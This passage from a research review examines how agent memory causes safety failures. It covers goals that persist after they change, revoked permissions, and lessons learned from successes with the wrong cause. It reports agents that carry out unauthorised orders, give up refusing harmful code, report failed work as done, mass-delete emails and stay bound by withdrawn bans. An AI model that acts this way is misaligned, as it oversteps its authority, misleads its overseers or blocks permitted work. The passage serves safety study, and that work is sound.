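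The results differ partly because the memory is compared with different baselines. The agents without persistent memory in *ScrambleToolBench* also made outdated calls, so unlike Xu and colleagues' novices, they were not new to the tools. A memory that an agent keeps updating can also record the new names, whereas in *Experience Rot* everything the agent remembered came from before the change. Memory did harm Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *ScrambleToolBench* attributes to a possible failure to update the memory properly.

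Studies also measure different things. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment, ProEvolve, in which records from earlier versions of an environment let agents make somewhat fewer tool calls but did not raise their success rate, and lowered it in several settings. The memory would have looked useful if only tool calls had been counted. In MCPEvol-Bench, agents did worse on modified versions of 123 real tool servers. Adding modules for memory, planning or reflection reduced the drop in performance, but this does not show that old experience is better than none.

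Finally, it matters who wrote the history. Researchers often give an agent a past that they have written themselves, and Xu and colleagues tested what difference this makes on the same tasks:

| Source of the out-of-date experience | Agents that checked the stored result | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier task | 30% | 46% |
| Written by the researchers, including a check | 84% | 88% |
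| Written by the researchers, without a check | 17% | 58% |

The agents copied the check along with the outdated call, and the check then exposed the error. Out-of-date experience appears to have lowered performance by 11 percentage points when the history included such a check, but it lowered performance by 54 points when the agents had gathered the experience themselves.

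## Safety evidence: outdated goals, limits and rewards in memory

An agent can use its tools correctly and still do the wrong thing because of what it remembers. Its memory may contain an outdated goal, a limit or permission that no longer applies, or a success that earned its reward for the wrong reason. Attackers can also plant false records, but the other failures can happen without an attacker.

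### Goals that outlast their replacement

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a stock-trading simulation to test whether agents drop an old goal. For 15 rounds, the goal in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) was to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the prompt to minimising the portfolio's emissions and ran ten more rounds. They sent no message announcing the change, and the agent could still see its earlier trades.

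Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models adopted it reliably and immediately.

Agents that identify the new goal may still not reverse actions taken for the old one. In another test, the agent's instructions from the start were to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 rounds and then maximise profit. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, played the first phase and ten rounds of the second before a newer model took over. After the 32-round phase, most of the newer models named the right goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds.

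If the agent has invested all its money, the drift score in these experiments equals the share of its portfolio in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Suppose an agent inherits 100 units of low-emission stock and buys 20 units of profitable stock each quarter. Its score is 0.83 after one quarter and still 0.33 after ten. The new purchases dilute the old holdings but don't remove them, as with old returns in Neural Episodic Control.

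*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the simulation, asked older models to state their goal at the end. The longer the first phase had lasted, the further their answers strayed from the instructions, usually towards a mixture of the two goals. In both studies, the old goal was in a long conversation rather than in a memory store that the agent searches. Unclear wording also explains some of the drift. In a related test, GPT-5-mini corrected its portfolio consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

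A stored preference can also be current but irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents five or six memories from a user's private life and then a professional task. For example, a memory that the user skims novels can lead an agent to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, these memories made 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often stored a preference without its context, so a reading habit could be recorded as a general wish for speed.

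Because the researchers refined each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, these rates show how badly agents can do rather than how often they do that badly. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove shared vocabulary, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. They also scanned the definitions of 6,062 public tools and flagged 10 per cent as vulnerable. In a test of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones.

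### Limits and permissions that no longer hold

An outdated ban makes an agent too cautious. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two of them before deciding. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and was not to be used again. A newer record, visible to any agent that looked up the memory's source, had withdrawn the ban. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount attractive.

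In the main run, with six Anthropic and OpenAI models, agents looked up the source of this memory in 20 per cent of episodes. When the memory left out the ban, they did so in 67 per cent, so wording a memory as a settled rule seems to discourage checking. After the ban was withdrawn, 77 per cent of decisions still followed it. The figure was 75 per cent in both a replication and a scenario about choosing a supplier.

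The agents that looked up the source followed the newer record in all 32 cases, so the problem was what agents chose to check. When Nakayashiki varied the number of lookups, agents checked the ban in 5 per cent of episodes with one lookup, 17 per cent with two, 42 per cent with three and 89 per cent with four. Ten other models showed the same overall pattern, but they differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, checked the ban in most episodes of the main run.

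An outdated permission is more dangerous, because the agent may do something that nobody has allowed. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one language model read an organisation's messages and keep a memory of who may do what. A second model then acted on that memory without seeing the messages. In one case, a buyer was allowed to order lunches and coffee for up to $6,000, and an amendment later narrowed this to lunches. An entry in the purchasing system, which could not grant permissions, then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model copied this category into the memory, and the second placed a $6,000 order for refreshments.

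The table shows average results for procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with seven models writing memories and two acting on them:

| How the first model keeps the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, with step-by-step updates | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the full history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
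| Structured records, with step-by-step updates | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| The same, with a rebuild from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver | 13.5% | 92.2% |

A model that updates its memory step by step receives only the previous memory and the new messages, so errors carry over from one update to the next. The acting models rarely detected these errors. When the memory contained a false permission, they acted on it in 99 per cent of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and kept everything else the same, the unauthorised actions almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that the memory caused them.

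Rebuilding the memory helps only until the next error. In one small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild was the last update and 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed it. The instruction about approvers lowered the average rate but nearly doubled the rate in cybersecurity, from 10.5 to 20.4 per cent.

Even if a memory system marks a permission as revoked, the agent may never see the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in all nine scenarios, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The search ranked records by similarity and passed on only their text, without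 status or date, so the agent could not tell which of the two contradictory rules was in force.

### Successes with the wrong cause

Memory can also worsen an agent's behaviour when all its records describe successes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the lessons in its prompt, although its weights had not changed. The comparison does not show which lessons were responsible, or whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect.

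They also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models of the time chose an action that resembled past successes but harmed the user or the business. No model chose such an action without the histories.

The ratings had never measured what the business wanted, so these records were not outdated. The error also differs from the memory-reward trap, in which a useless memory gets credit for a success that another memory produced, because the remembered action did earn the high rating.

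One simulated customer-service agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, shows how such a success can feed itself. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round:

1. Between rounds 50 and 60, a customer made an unreasonable request for a refund, and the agent granted it.
2. The customer gave a high rating.
3. The experience entered the agent's memory as a success.
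4. The agent adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.
5. At round 60, its safety on the test requests suddenly collapsed.

The loop can continue, because each further refund will probably please a customer and add another success to the memory, which doesn't record the shop's loss. In the two-corridor building, an agent that keeps going left receives the new reward of 1 each time. The customer-service agent is more like one whose display still shows 4 while the building's owner receives 1, so no amount of new experience would correct it. If the shop introduced a stricter refund policy, customers' ratings would still support the old rule.

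In other settings, the agent's own report can replace the rating. Xu and colleagues' agents reported almost all their failed tasks as done. An agent that used such reports to label its records would store those failures as successes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success was the most common kind of false claim, at 69.3 per cent. One agent passed 225 tests but pushed its work to the wrong branch of a software project, then reported that it was done.

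An independent check of the answer may not help, because a bad procedure can produce a correct answer. *Hippo* (2026) describes a web agent asked to find the user's software repositories with more than 100 stars. There were none, so "N/A" was correct, and the agent stored the lesson that it should answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. In three related tasks there were matching repositories, but the agent retrieved the lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version stored a lesson to sort the repositories by stars and check the numbers, and every attempt succeeded. By then the designers had both filtered out lucky successes and stopped showing the correct answer to the model that wrote the lessons, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

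The cause of a success is sometimes unclear even to a careful observer. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot learned to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training attempts, the success signal came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. Its memory included a note that the cause was unclear but still contained advice to make such adjustments, and the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. Final results can also hide harm from a memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found that agents still passed 5 of the 16 tasks in which they had used a memory harmfully, though this is a small sample.

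### Correcting and deleting records

Stored records have an important safety advantage over trained weights because people can much more easily read them, date them, trace them to their sources and delete them.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) showed that such edits can be precise. They left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with text files as their only lasting memory. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new building blocks. After the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, it built two towers in an hour instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Erasing this claim significantly raised its score for building a tall tower.

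These tests covered three hand-picked agents, with five runs per task. The researchers knew what to erase, but the agents themselves rarely deleted anything they had written.

Deleting a wrong record can also leave the agent without information it needs. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, changed one important record in each of 150 coding tasks, most of them for an agent that had to act and some for one that had to stop. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

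| The important record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, but the agent has to ask for approval | 36.0% | 0% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deletion prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the agent's ability to do the task. The researchers' system, StateWise, finds the records that matter by having the model plan again with one record missing or altered. If the planned action changes, StateWise verifies that record. It looks up facts in the live system, asks the developer about intent, saves the correction and has the agent make a new plan. In one example, an outdated record indicated that a project branch was unprotected, and the agent was about to overwrite the branch by force. StateWise found that the branch was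 now protected and corrected the record, and the agent submitted its changes for review instead.

Agents did better with StateWise than with a correct record, so some of the improvement must come from its other checks. But the corrections also had a lasting effect. In 32 sequences of four tasks where only the memory carried over, agents completed 92.7 per cent of the later tasks after a correction and 1 per cent if the wrong record stayed. The method needs a reliable source for each kind of record. The live system shows whether a branch is protected, but only the developer can say that the project's aim has changed.

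It is hard to find everything that needs deleting because agents write new memories from old ones. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message leaves the memories derived from it in place, and version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory system, also saves the text of deleted memories in a history table. According to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), summaries, saved outputs and skills based on a record can remain available after someone deletes or corrects the record.

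*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models failed to delete information at a user's request, even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Removing the messages that matched the request was not enough, because later messages depended on them. A system that tracked these dependencies deleted much more while remaining useful. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes whether information stays readable after deletion from whether it still influences decisions, and lists the second as untested for editable memory systems.

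### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Expiry dates work if someone enters them and the search applies them. By default, mem0 withheld a revoked policy when Shen and colleagues gave it an expiry date. When they announced the change in ordinary text instead, mem0 added the new policy without retiring the old one. They built a filter that checks each record as the agent reads it. The filter withheld revoked policies wherever the revocation mark was visible or the returned records contradicted each other.

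When Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source to every memory, agents checked the withdrawn ban no more often than before. But a one-sentence rule to prefer checking memories that limit one of the options raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. In that test, though, the outdated limit applied to the most tempting option. Elsewhere, an agent following the rule might use its lookups on limits that still hold.

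In tests by Peng and colleagues, confirmation before acting prevented every unsafe action, but the agents completed few tasks and the wrong record stayed in memory. An agent can also lose the instruction to ask for confirmation. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which an email agent lost this instruction from its owner when it condensed its context, then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review. A confirmation rule is therefore safer in the software that carries out the actions than in the agent's memory.

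The evidence on ignoring memories that do not fit the task is mixed. In the scenarios of Dabas and colleagues, where private life and work were clearly separate, a filter that used a small language model to judge relevance removed every misleading preference. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. MemRL ignores memories that fall below a minimum similarity to the request. None of these studies tested such a threshold after a goal or permission had changed, but outdated records would usually be similar enough to pass it.

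Warnings in the prompt help only partly. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered the share of settings that worsened for GPT-5.4 from 50 to 33 per cent. With neutral memories, the share was 7 per cent. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, which reduced the share of harmful choices in their rating cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

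Other remedies are still proposals. Dabas and colleagues suggest training models on examples that penalise misusing personal memories. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents share their notes, since different agents tend to record different false beliefs.
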